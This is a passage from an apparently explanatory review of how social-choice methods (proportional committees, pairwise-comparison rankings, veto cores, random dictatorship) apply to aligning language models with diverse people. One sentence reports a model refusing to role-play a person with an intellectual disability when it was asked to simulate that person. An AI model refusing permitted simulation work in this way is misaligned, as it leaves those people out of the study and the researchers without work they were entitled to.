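| Expanding approvals on the actual replies | All | Always, by the theorem |
| Expanding approvals on predicted positions | k | More often than the two methods below, at every slate size in both data sets |
| k-means on predicted positions | k | Less often |
| Random selection | k | Less often |

The last three methods all did worse as the slate grew. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect this is because larger slates entitle smaller groups to representation, and small prediction errors can more easily hide those groups.

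mPJR+ doesn't measure how useful a slate is. In reply to one prompt, about 80% of the simulated people said pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. A group needed 25% of the people to claim one of the four places, so the dissenters were too few. The expanding approvals rule picked four supporters whose replies all begin with nearly the same sentence. That slate passed, but a user reading it wouldn't learn that anyone disagreed. The k-means slate had three supporters and one opponent, about as close to 80–20 as four replies can get, but it failed because the opponent took a place that the dense centre of the majority could claim.

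On another prompt, about political activism by high-school students, the proposed method failed mPJR+ and random selection passed. The published examples are ones that were easy to plot, so they don't show how often this happens.

The experiments test whether ten simulated people represent the pool of simulated people, but not whether the pool represents the humans it simulates. Kraiczy and colleagues treated each simulated reply as exactly what the person wanted, which sets α to zero, and no participant saw the replies written in their name. They acknowledge this limitation and warn against deploying the routing method without accurate simulations.

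Their Reddit data suggest that α is far from zero. Among pairs of replies that both stated a verdict, when the human blamed the poster, the simulation gave the opposite verdict 87% of the time. Suppose a fifth of users blame the poster. If only 13% of them keep that verdict in the simulation, those who do make up less than 3% of the pool. A fifth of the users would be entitled to two of ten replies, but a group this small is entitled to none, so the slate could fully satisfy mPJR+ and still leave out the users who blame the poster.

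### How faithful simulated people are

Simulations match individuals best when the model has a lot of information about each person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* compares participants' answers to a long-running US survey with simulated ones, and adjusts for how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based on interviews reached 83% of participants' own consistency, those based on surveys 82%, those based on both 86%, and those based only on demographic details 74%. So if a person repeats 80% of their answers, the best simulation matches about 69% of that person's answers and the demographic one about 59%. The richer simulations also had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups.

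Other studies find less benefit from the extra information. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations built from full personal profiles were only slightly more accurate for individuals than simulations built from demographics alone. The full-profile simulations gave answers closer to those of the demographic simulations than to those of the real people, which suggests that the model relied on stereotypes even when it had better information. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures, and the correlation between individuals and their simulations was only about 0.2.

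A proportional rule can tolerate some of this flattening. mPJR+ only compares distances, so if all differences of opinion shrank by the same factor, it would select the same people, though their replies would be blander. But a group can lose representation if the simulation flattens its views more than those of other groups. Suppose 15% of a population shares a distinctive view, which entitles them to one of ten replies. If the simulation reproduces that view for only 60% of them, they make up 9% of the pool, less than the 10% needed for that reply.

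There is good evidence that errors are uneven in this way. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested a language model on US survey data and found that replacing a person's entire demographic identity changed its answers by less than 2% of their error. Racial attributes gave the weakest results and were the most sensitive to wording. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated members of two groups that disagree strongly in real data often gave very similar answers.

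Simulations can also misrepresent people who disagree with most of their own demographic group. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models told to express a particular opinion sometimes replaced it with one stereotypical of the simulated person's group. Other people may be left out of the pool altogether because a model refuses to simulate them. In tests reported in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), one model sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against demeaning portrayals of vulnerable groups.

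Predictions for whole groups look better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulated answers to unseen questions differed from the real distributions by 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 for the national figure. This is a small improvement over methods that don't simulate anyone. It also doesn't show that any particular simulated person is accurate, which matters because SAGE presents the replies of particular people.

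Survey companies remain cautious about replacing real respondents with simulated ones, though they have a commercial interest in the question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report for the survey firm Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried four common approaches to simulating respondents and concluded that none could replace real ones. Gallup is testing simulated answers but still relies on surveys of real people for national estimates.

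How much this matters depends on what the chatbot claims. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue and report their opinions. The simulated people didn't reliably reproduce the population's pattern of opinion, but they produced varied and reasoned arguments. A chatbot could use them to show a user considerations they hadn't thought of, and for that purpose it would hardly matter whether four or six of the ten replies favoured military service. If the chatbot also says that the ten replies represent the country, that claim needs evidence from real people, at least on a sample of questions, that the pool from which the replies are selected has the right proportions.

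## Incomplete and dishonest votes

Real people usually each provide only a small part of the information a voting rule requires, and some may answer falsely to gain influence.

### What pooled comparisons hide

LMArena is a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and pick the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show what this ranking can miss, using six AI models, a to f, and two possible populations of users.

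| Population | Rankings, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Divided | 60% abcdef, 40% fedcba |
| Mixed | 10% each: abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, for every pair of models, 60% of people prefer the one with the earlier letter. The pooled comparisons are therefore identical, and the fitted ranking is abcdef either way. If users try only the top three models, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the divided population find only the three models they like least.

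Knowing which choices came from the same person helps tell the two populations apart. Collecting more comparisons without that information wouldn't help, because the percentages would stay the same. If everyone compares f with a, then with b, then with c, f gets 40% each time in both populations. But in the divided population the same 40% of people pick f every time, while in the mixed population nobody picks f all three times.

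### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a condition on lists of models. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable list for every k. In the divided population, the top three models, a, b and c, are not a locally stable list because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is a third.

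The list a, b, f would pass in both populations. But in the mixed one it would include a model that nobody ranks above fourth and leave out c, the favourite of 20% of users. A site that can't tell the populations apart has to accept these drawbacks or risk failing the 40%.

Sometimes no locally stable list exists, because of the same kind of cycle that can leave the core empty when voters give numerical scores. Suppose nine users form three trios. Each trio has its own three favourite models, which its members rank in a cycle. With five places, at least one trio gets no more than one of its models, and two of its members then prefer the same unlisted model to every model on the list. They make up 22% of users, more than the permitted 20%.

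Haghtalab and colleagues therefore aim for an approximate version with a limit of γ/k. Their method fills the list in rounds.

1. It computes a lottery over small sets of models. The lottery is balanced so that, for any other model, only a small share of users would be expected to prefer it to the whole set drawn.
2. It picks one of these sets. A user counts as satisfied if the set's best model is, for them, at least as good as the best model in a quarter of the sets the lottery might have drawn.
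3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with half as many places.

Ignoring estimation errors, each round leaves at most a quarter of its users unsatisfied, so the number of users shrinks faster than the number of places. The share of all users who count as satisfied but still prefer a given missing model is at most 8/k from the first round, 4/k from the second, 2/k from the third, and so on, for a total of at most 16/k.

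That bound is too weak for most leaderboards. A share can't exceed 100%, so a bound of 16/k guarantees nothing for lists of 16 models or fewer. To rank all the models, the method joins lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models. This raises the proven factor from 16 to 64, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the top 64 places.

The method asks each user for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, since k comparisons are enough to find out whether someone prefers a model to everything on a list of k models. But it has to repeat such checks many times, and keeping the estimation error to 5 percentage points multiplies the number of comparisons by about 400. A user could completely rank 20 models in at most 69 comparisons, so the method saves comparisons only when there are far more models.

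The method did much better in tests than the theorem guarantees. It has to choose which models each user compares, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on LMArena's recorded votes. Instead, they ranked LMArena's top 20 models separately for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt, and simulated users whose preferences varied around one of these rankings. When preferences varied little, LMArena's current ranking violated local stability in its top four and its top five. With moderate variation, it did so only in its top five. Two versions of the new method produced stable lists at every length. The better of them adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee.

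A Bradley-Terry ranking can fail on plausible preferences, but nobody has shown how common such preferences are among LMArena's real users. The simulation gives each user one fixed ranking, although a real user may want one model for writing code and another for writing letters.

Like justified representation (JR), local stability guarantees a big enough group only one acceptable model, however large the group is. Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC), which gives larger groups several places, seems unattainable with this kind of data. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that even if people rank any k models the site chooses, no method can reliably tell whether a list of k models meets PSC.

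### Proportionality from pairwise data

Kim and colleagues ask how close a policy can come to proportionality when the developer has only pooled comparisons. Their ideal is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random for each reply and gives that person's favourite answer, so the probability of each answer equals the share of people who rank it first.

The letters a to f in the table above can stand for answers to a prompt. In the divided population, random dictatorship picks answer a 60% of the time and answer f 40% of the time. In the mixed population, it picks answer a 50% of the time, answer b 30% and answer c 20%. Both populations produce the same pooled comparisons, so no method that uses only those comparisons can produce the right result for both.

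They do limit the possibilities, though. People who rank an answer first choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the answer's worst result against any rival. Call this worst result u. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its u:

π(i) = u(i) / (u(1) + … + u(M)), where M is the number of answers.

This is exact with two answers. In the emoji example, the limits are 60% and 40%, so the policy uses emojis 40% of the time. It is much less accurate with six answers. In both populations, the limits are 60% for answer a and 40% for each of the others, which add up to 260%, so the policy gives answer a 23% of the time and each of the others 15%. In the divided population, f gets 15% instead of 40%, while b, c, d and e, which are nobody's favourites, together get 62%.

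Each answer is guaranteed at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits, which is 38% of that share in this example. A developer can calculate this figure from the comparisons before using the policy. But with M answers, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of the true share for every population. If every comparison is a tie, the safest policy gives each answer equally often, so each gets a share of 1/M. Yet half the people may rank one answer first and the other half rank it last, in which case its share should be 1/2. Language models can write a practically unlimited number of answers, so the guarantee is useful only if few of them are serious contenders.

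Kim and colleagues tested the method on real rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, then used simulated raters to train a small open language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three further tests. In the first of these, 1,000 raters ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of raters wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. The answers differed in expertise (suited to a schoolchild or a PhD student) in one test and in style (friendly or unfriendly) in the other. The win rate below is against random choice for the films and against the untrained model for the other tests. "Share received" is the fraction of its proportional share that the worst-served group got.

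| Test | Standard method: win rate | Share received | Proportional method: win rate | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.78 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Colours | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Expertise | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Style | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The win rates are lower partly because a proportional policy sometimes gives a minority's favourite answer, which loses most comparisons. A setting called β lets the developer move gradually from the proportional policy towards one that always gives the answer with the highest limit.

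The language-model results are disappointing. The theory allows exact proportionality when there are only two competing answers, but the worst-served group got 14% of its share in one test and 50% in the other. In the expertise test, the proportional method hardly differed from standard training. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect of β in these tests largely to noise from the AI model that sorted the answers into groups. They call the findings initial evidence.

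If there are only a few possible answers, a developer can avoid the problem by using random dictatorship, which requires asking each person only for their favourite.

### When voters see only a few candidates

Approval votes can be incomplete too. In a discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan on the Polis platform, participants submitted 197 comments, but each participant voted on fewer than 11 on average. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) study how to choose a proportional committee of comments from votes like these.

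If a platform decides in advance which comments each person will see, it can need impractically many voters to choose a representative set. Suppose that two comments will win, half the voters approve only comment 1, and the other half approve comments 2 and 3. Comment 1 must win, or half the voters get nothing. But each comment has 50% approval, so the platform can't tell the comments apart unless somebody votes on at least two of them, and a random choice of two leaves out comment 1 a third of the time. With 197 comments, there are 19,306 pairs that might matter. For larger committees, the platform may need the same person's votes on more than two comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of voters needed can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the comments multiplies the number of voters needed by 2,048.

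The method therefore uses earlier votes to decide which comments later voters see. It keeps a provisional committee of comments and shows each new voter the whole committee, along with some other comments. These votes are enough to estimate how much a comment would add to the PAV score. When swapping a new comment into the committee looks likely to raise the score, the method makes the swap.

With enough voters, the resulting committee satisfies EJR with high probability, but the number required by the proof can be impractically large. For 197 comments, five winners and 20 votes per person, the proven formula requires about 4.3 billion voters for 95% certainty. If groups must be twice the usual size to have a claim to representation, it still requires about 13 million.

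Real discussions seem to be much easier. Halpern and colleagues tested an improved version, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 voters. Each voter saw 20 comments. In 83% of cases, the committees passed a test that guarantees EJR, and they came fairly close in the rest. Committees chosen by counting approvals failed the same test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

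These "complete" votes were mostly estimates. The researchers filled the gaps in the Polis data with software that predicts a person's votes from those of similar people, which probably makes opinions look more orderly than they are. They also removed comments with more than 60% approval, because such comments make proportionality too easy to achieve.

Another test combined votes from two Reddit forums, one for general politics and one for conservatives, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When the ten most approved comments were selected, about 60% of voters approved at least seven of them, but about 25% approved one or none. PAV with full information reduced these shares to about 40% and less than 10%. The adaptive method came close to these results even though each voter saw less than 1% of the comments.

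Organisers who can't choose what voters see can still check a committee against the votes they have. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) studies two tests: whether a committee would satisfy JR for at least one way of filling in the missing votes, and whether it would for every way. A computer can easily run either test by checking one carefully chosen way of filling the gaps. For the stricter test, this is the worst case, where, of the candidates they haven't seen, voters reject every winner and approve every loser. With 95% of votes missing, hardly any committee would pass the stricter test.

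### Hiding support for a sure winner

Even complete votes may be dishonest, and proportional rules give people a reason to lie. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with five voters and three seats. Three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV elects a, b and c, with 8.5 points against 8.17 for a, b and d. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only d, the totals become 7 and 7.33, so a, b and d win. The voter now gets three approved winners instead of two. Candidates a and b had enough support from others to win anyway, so the voter could leave them off the ballot and appear to have no other approved winners, which gave their vote for d more weight.

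The same trick could eliminate a principle that several groups like. In the election with a hundred people, PAV elects four A principles and D, the only principle with support from more than one group (the privacy voters and the child-protection voters). If the privacy voters all leave D off their ballots, PAV elects three A's, one B principle, and either D or a C principle, which are now tied. The privacy voters then have one winner they approve of, or two if D wins the tie. The child-protection voters can reason in the same way. If both groups leave D off, it gets no votes, and the winners are three A's, one B and one C.

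A different proportional rule won't fix this. In 2018, Peters published a proof that no rule that returns a single committee can meet two very modest conditions together. The proof had a gap, and he had to add a third condition to repair it in 2020.

- **Proportionality:** suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least a quota of voters approve c and nobody else, c wins.
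- **Strategyproofness:** by leaving approved candidates off their ballot, no voter can get all the approved winners they would have had anyway plus at least one more.
- **Weak efficiency:** a candidate whom nobody approves doesn't win if enough other candidates have some support.

The theorem applies when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats. It assumes a much weaker form of proportionality than JR, so every rule that satisfies JR is open to manipulation unless it fills seats with candidates nobody wants. For other numbers of voters, Peters proves a similar result with the Droop quota, as long as there are at least k² voters, where k is the number of seats.

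A computer search found the core of the proof, which has three voters, three seats and four candidates. Suppose the ballots are ab, c and d. Proportionality requires c and d to win, and we can assume the third winner is a. Now let the second voter approve a as well as c. The winners must stay the same, or this voter could gain by hiding a. Next, let the first voter drop a, so that the ballots are b, ac and d. Then b and d must win, and the third winner must be c, because if it were a, the first voter would have gained by hiding it. More steps of these two kinds lead to the ballots ab, c and ad, with a, b and c as the winners. But the third voter can now hide a, which brings back the original ballots and elects both a and d, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

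*Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) studies the same conflict when voters approve parties, each of which can win several seats.

Counting approvals is strategyproof but not proportional. Random dictatorship is both, in the sense that nobody gains by naming an answer other than their favourite and each answer appears in proportion to its support. The theorem doesn't apply to random dictatorship because it chooses the result at random.

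Individual voters may not exploit this often, because they have to know which candidates would win without their vote, and one voter among thousands rarely changes the result. An organised group that can see the running totals is a more realistic threat.

### Limiting what a group can gain

Most rules can't be made fully strategyproof, so Kim and colleagues limit how much a group can gain by lying. In their example of ordinary RLHF, 30% of raters rank three answers ABC, 45% rank them BAC and 25% rank them CAB. The Borda count puts A first, with 1.3 points per person to B's 1.2 and C's 0.5. If the 45% instead report BCA, A falls to 0.85 and B wins. Without the penalty term, the policy then always gives B, so a minority of raters gets its first choice every time by falsely ranking A last.

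Under their own method, honest votes set the limits at 55% for A, 45% for B and 25% for C, so B appears 36% of the time. After the same lie, A's limit drops to 30% and B appears 45% of the time. The liars gain nine percentage points, which only brings them up to their proportional share.

A group can't always be limited to its share of the population. Under the general theorem, a group with share w can get its favourite answer at most (1 + w)/2 of the time, so a group of 20% could reach 60% in the worst case. Kim and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which depends on how well the group's favourite does against its rivals. Under this bound, a group with less than half the population can get its favourite more than half the time only if that answer also beats every rival head to head.

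In the film experiment, lying gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method with β = 1.

### Near-duplicate candidates

People can also influence the result by changing the options. In the Borda example at the start, B won although A beat it by 60 to 40. Suppose C is a slightly worse copy of B. Without C, A would have won. Adding C gives B a hundred wins over C, so a reward model fitted to the comparisons scores B above A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses this problem for models trained on human feedback.

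Proportional methods can be just as vulnerable. Suppose the emoji example had a second emoji answer that people liked exactly as much as the first, so that they split evenly between the two. Each emoji answer would have a limit of 40%, and the plain answer would have a limit of 60%. Under population-proportional alignment, emojis would then appear in 57% of replies instead of 40%. With ten equally liked emoji answers, they would appear in 87%. Random dictatorship would stay at 40%, because the same supporters would be split among the emoji answers.

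Committee rules can also reward copies. Under EJR, an exact copy of D would make the majority lose a seat, as the second shared principle, E, did in the earlier example.

Local stability has a similar weakness. Suppose 60% of users have the same favourite AI model, and its developer releases a slightly altered version that half of them marginally prefer. Each version is now the favourite of 30% of users. That is more than a quarter, so both must appear in the top four, even though most users could hardly tell them apart.

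An obvious remedy is to merge near-duplicates or give each of them less weight, so that ten copies together count as one. Someone has to choose how to measure similarity, though. A program that compares wording would rate two principles as almost the same if they differ only by the word "not", and it could miss that two principles with hardly any words in common require the same behaviour.

### Fake voters

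Fake or duplicated voters threaten all of these guarantees, including the limits on manipulation, because the guarantees all depend on each group's share of the voters. A group that doubles its apparent size can double its claim to representation without breaking any rule.

With n real voters and k seats, filling a quota takes n/(k − 1) fake voters. In the election with 100 people and five seats, that is 25. Their effect depends on the voting rule. The results below assume that they all approve the same five new principles.

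| Fake voters | Seats they win by counting approvals | Seats they win under PAV |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 61 | 5 | 2 |

PAV makes a small fraud worthwhile but limits the damage from a larger one. Simply counting approvals gives the 25 fake voters no seats, because each A principle has 60 supporters, but would give 61 fake voters every seat. Which rule is safer depends on how many fake voters an attacker can create.

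Fake voters can also do harm without winning a seat. In an electorate of a hundred, the twenty privacy voters make up exactly one quota. Adding a single fake voter raises the quota to 20.2, so the privacy voters are no longer guaranteed a seat.

Adaptive platforms are also vulnerable to manipulation by early voters. The proof by Halpern and colleagues assumes that every new voter is a random draw from the population, but a coordinated group could arrive early and vote down its opponents' comments. The improved version of the method would then show those comments to fewer people. Halpern and colleagues note that choosing in advance which comments to show each voter would prevent voters from influencing what others see, but their theorem implies that this is impractical.

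Organisers can guard against false accounts by inviting a random sample of people and checking who they are, though this costs more than an open website and gives up some anonymity. Open consultations are harder to protect, especially now that a language model can write a different plausible opinion for each false account. Rater data needs checking even when every rater is genuine, because pooling gives someone who submits ten times as many comparisons as another rater ten times the influence.

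## When the committee has to give one answer

Proportional seats don't guarantee proportional influence. Suppose a developer settles the emoji dispute by choosing five reward models, three that favour plain answers and two that favour emojis, to match the 60–40 split among raters. The five models vote on each prompt, and the majority decides. The plain answer wins three to two every time, so the 40% of raters who prefer emojis never get an answer they like. The replies are the same as they would be if all five models favoured plain answers.

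The two seats do help when the majority splits over something else, such as how long answers should be, because the two emoji models then have the deciding votes. A small group can have more influence than its share. If three groups hold two, two and one of the five seats, any two groups make a majority, so the group with one seat is as powerful as either of the others. But if they hold three, one and one, the two small groups have no power. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, models voters who care only about the committee's final decisions. His results suggest that the best rule for electing a committee depends on how the committee will decide.

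The members don't have to vote, though. Halpern and colleagues list other ways to use an ensemble of reward models, each with its own trained policy, and relate them to the three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined.

| Use of the five members | Form of pluralism | What the 40% get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all five answers | Overton | Two of the five answers to every prompt | Replies are long, and some answers can't coexist |
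| Let the user choose a member | Steerable | An answer they like whenever they are the user | Nobody but the user has a say |
| Draw a member at random | Distributional | An answer they like on about 40% of prompts | The same request gets different replies |
| Write one synthesis | Overton, if it keeps every view | Whatever the writer keeps | No guarantee covers the final text |

### Showing every answer, or letting the user choose

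Showing the whole slate preserves the proportions, since the reader sees three answers of one kind and two of the other. But reading three nearly identical answers wastes time, and merging duplicates leaves one answer of each kind, which hides the 60–40 split. Overton pluralism permits merging because it requires only that every reasonable answer appear. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can create a false balance between views. They suggest stating how much support each view has, although in 2024 they thought language models were bad at this. Here the developer already knows the weights and could print them beside the answers, so the model wouldn't have to estimate support.

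Whether a reply covers the range of opinion is hard to measure. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can only test for viewpoints that its data collection turned up. Some benchmarks ask people which perspectives are acceptable, while others extract claims from online discussions. Scores also depend on the judge. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to cover many perspectives in one answer, and the model beat two alternatives under every automatic judge tried. But replacing one judge with another raised all the scores reported for one of those alternatives by at least 65%. Such scores can show which method covers more, but not how much of public opinion a reply leaves out.

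If users choose a committee member instead, the size of each group hardly matters. Someone who likes emojis needs only one model that uses them, so a second adds nothing unless it differs in some other way. Proportionality then matters only when the developer decides which few models to build. Sorensen and colleagues note that somebody must also decide which perspectives users may select, and that a broad label can reduce a group to a stereotype. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

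### Drawing a member at random

A fresh draw for each reply preserves the proportions on average. Over 100 prompts, the 40% who want emojis would usually get them in 30 to 50 answers. But a user could get emojis in one reply and none in the next. Drawing once per conversation fixes that, but then two people who ask the same question may get opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues add that a distributional model often repeats harmful opinions if they are common, unless the developer first excludes unreasonable answers.

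*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defends a division like this as giving everyone an equal voice. It studies systems that repeatedly pick one option, which gives each person some reward. Everyone controls an equal share of the probability and can put it only on their favourite option, as in random dictatorship. If two people want option 1 and one wants option 2, maximising the total reward would always pick option 1, and equalising rewards would pick each option half the time. Equal voice would pick option 1 with probability 2/3 and option 2 with probability 1/3.

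Each person's share has to go to their first choice, however good their second choice is. Caiata and colleagues imagine two children who both most want the front seat of a car. One always gets the better back seat, while the other alternates between the front and the worse back seat. The two may be equally satisfied on average, but the first child never sits in front.

Ignoring second choices can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of three people has a favourite worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a fourth option is worth 0.9 to all three. Picking one of the favourites at random gives each person 1/3 on average. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses to give everyone an equal voice. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, would let the voters bargain first. In their "proportional chances voting", an option's chance of winning equals its share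 of the votes. All three people would do better by agreeing to vote for the fourth option, which would then be certain to win. Even a large majority has a reason to bargain, because it could lose the draw.

The draw might still pick something that almost nobody wants. Because Newberry and Ord designed their scheme for Bostrom's moral parliament, whose delegates are imaginary, they can have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, then choose the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord admit that real delegates would notice this over time. Simulated delegates might not, but the people they represent could reasonably object to the trick.

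Bargaining can also fail. In Newberry and Ord's main example, a hundred delegates choose a dinner. Forty care only about human welfare, and prefer pork pie to clams and clams to lentil curry. The other sixty strongly oppose the pork pie, and ten of them also strongly oppose the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because nobody strongly objects to it. But the curry is the last choice of the first forty delegates, who have little reason to trade a 40% chance of pork pie for it unless the others concede something on another decision.

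### Writing a synthesis

A synthesis of the selected replies gives every user the same answer, but proportional selection guarantees nothing about what that answer contains. For simulation-augmented generation, Kraiczy and colleagues prove guarantees only for the selection of replies and leave the merging for future work. Ten proportionally selected replies could therefore be merged into a paragraph that gives only the most common view.

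Some systems produce that result by design. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to write a "consensus view" with a prompt that tells it to count the opinions for and against and respect the majority's decision. If a committee split three to two, the model would write the majority's position.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, also relies on a majority rule. A language model turns a group's opinions into 16 candidate statements, models of the members rank them, and the Schulze rule picks a winner. The machine does this four times. The real members then rank the four winners, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement. This rule elects any candidate that beats every other head to head, even if the minority detests it. Tessler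 and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues note that this was an average across the experiments, with no guarantee for any particular group.

More direct tests compare a summary with the opinions that went into it. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants reported whether they thought their opinion was a minority one, and the researchers compared how well the summaries represented those who did and those who didn't. People can be wrong about how common their views are, so the study also used software to identify unusual opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues as showing that such summaries systematically under-represent minority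 views and vary with the order in which the model reads the opinions. If that is right, a developer can't assume that a model given a proportional set of replies will preserve the proportions in its summary.

One response is to impose rules on the text. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes that every synthesis represent the major groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism, name the conflicts it hasn't resolved and link its phrases to the contributions that support them. Software would flag any group whose views are too unlike everything in the text. This would make omissions easier to spot, but a group guaranteed a mention could still get less than its proportional share.

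*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness criterion as the statement is written, and the criterion depends on whether the system may draw its statement from a lottery. If it may, the method aims for a version of the core, in which no group could use its share of the probability to get a lottery that all its members prefer. If it must give a single statement, the method instead tries to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. This protects one person as strongly as a group of forty, so group size no longer counts.

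### Decisions that can't be divided

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for picking locks, and three of the five members would refuse while two would comply. Showing every member's answer means showing the instructions. Letting the user choose also gives the instructions to anyone who wants them. A random draw produces a refusal 60% of the time, but a user who asks ten times has a 99% chance of getting the instructions at least once. All three methods in effect let the two permissive members overrule the majority.

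The developer could hold the draw once, in advance, and keep the result, so that asking again doesn't change the answer. The 40% then have a 40% chance of deciding the whole policy, and whoever loses gets nothing. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Proportional chances voting doesn't help much either, because two options leave no compromise to bargain for. Choosing the option with the most votes lets the majority decide.

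Irreversible actions, such as an AI agent deleting the only copy of some records, are harder still. If the agent draws a new member to decide each time the question comes up, the records are lost the first time it draws someone who wants to delete them. A developer could instead require four of the five members to agree before the agent acts. This rule isn't proportional, because any two members can block the deletion but two members can't force it. It is still sensible if wrongly deleting records is worse than wrongly keeping them.

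Looking for more options before voting often helps. A chatbot could explain how locks work without giving step-by-step instructions, and an agent could move the records to an archive. A group can then settle for something between its best and worst outcomes.

### One compromise policy

A developer could look for a single policy that every sizeable group can tolerate, instead of choosing a committee. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study people who face the same situations and possible actions but have different reward functions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it would lead to each combination of situation and action. These points fill a geometric space, and a share of its volume stands for a share of all policies.

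This lets them use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. The idea is that x% of the people should be able to veto x% of the alternatives.

A policy is in the **proportional veto core** if there is no group S whose members all prefer more than a share 1 − |S|/n of all possible policies to it.

In the emoji example, let e be the share of replies with emojis, and suppose 60 people want e as low as possible and 40 want it as high as possible. The 40 can veto a policy if they prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it, which is true whenever e is below 0.4. The 60 can veto a policy if they prefer more than 40% of the alternatives to it, which is true whenever e is above 0.4. The only policy left is e = 0.4, which is exactly proportional.

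Letting people strike out policies in turn gives the same result. Each of the hundred people removes the remaining policies they like least, up to 1% of the original set. The sixty remove everything above 0.4 and the forty remove everything below it. Alamdari and colleagues use a version of this procedure, then pick the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

The forty lose this protection when the decision is indivisible. If the only alternatives are "refuse" and "comply", each is half of all alternatives. That is enough for the sixty to veto the option they dislike, since they need only more than 40%. The forty would need more than 60%, so they can't veto either option, and the veto core is the majority's choice. A compromise policy can give the forty their share of emojis only because it can vary its replies.

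The result also depends on how alternatives are counted. Chooi and colleagues use the veto core to choose a single statement, and measure a set of statements by how likely a language model is to write one of them. Suppose 99 out of 100 generated statements are neutral, one insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule would pick the insult if voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters can block it if they all prefer the neutral statements. But if a model wrote statements for one side of a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, that side would win with only 40% support. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model matters, and suggest using a fairly neutral one or having the model write from the perspectives of randomly chosen voters.

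*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the veto core to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. It also proposes a family of rules with an adjustable balance between majority power and minority protection.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider quantile fairness, which scores a policy for each person by the share of all policies that the person likes no better. They prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e (about 37%) for everyone, and that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Their "max-quantile" rule makes the lowest score as high as possible. In the emoji example, it would set the variable e to 0.5, because the number of people on each side doesn't affect the result.

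They tested this rule, but not the veto core, in a simulation where an inspector could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. When each of five people cared about a different warehouse, maximising the total reward almost ignored one of them and gave a Gini coefficient of 0.44, compared with 0.02 for the max-quantile rule. With ten people who each cared about a random set of warehouses, the figures were 0.20 and 0.06. They deliberately gave people rewards on different scales, which distorts a total but not quantiles, so the gap would probably be smaller with comparable scales.

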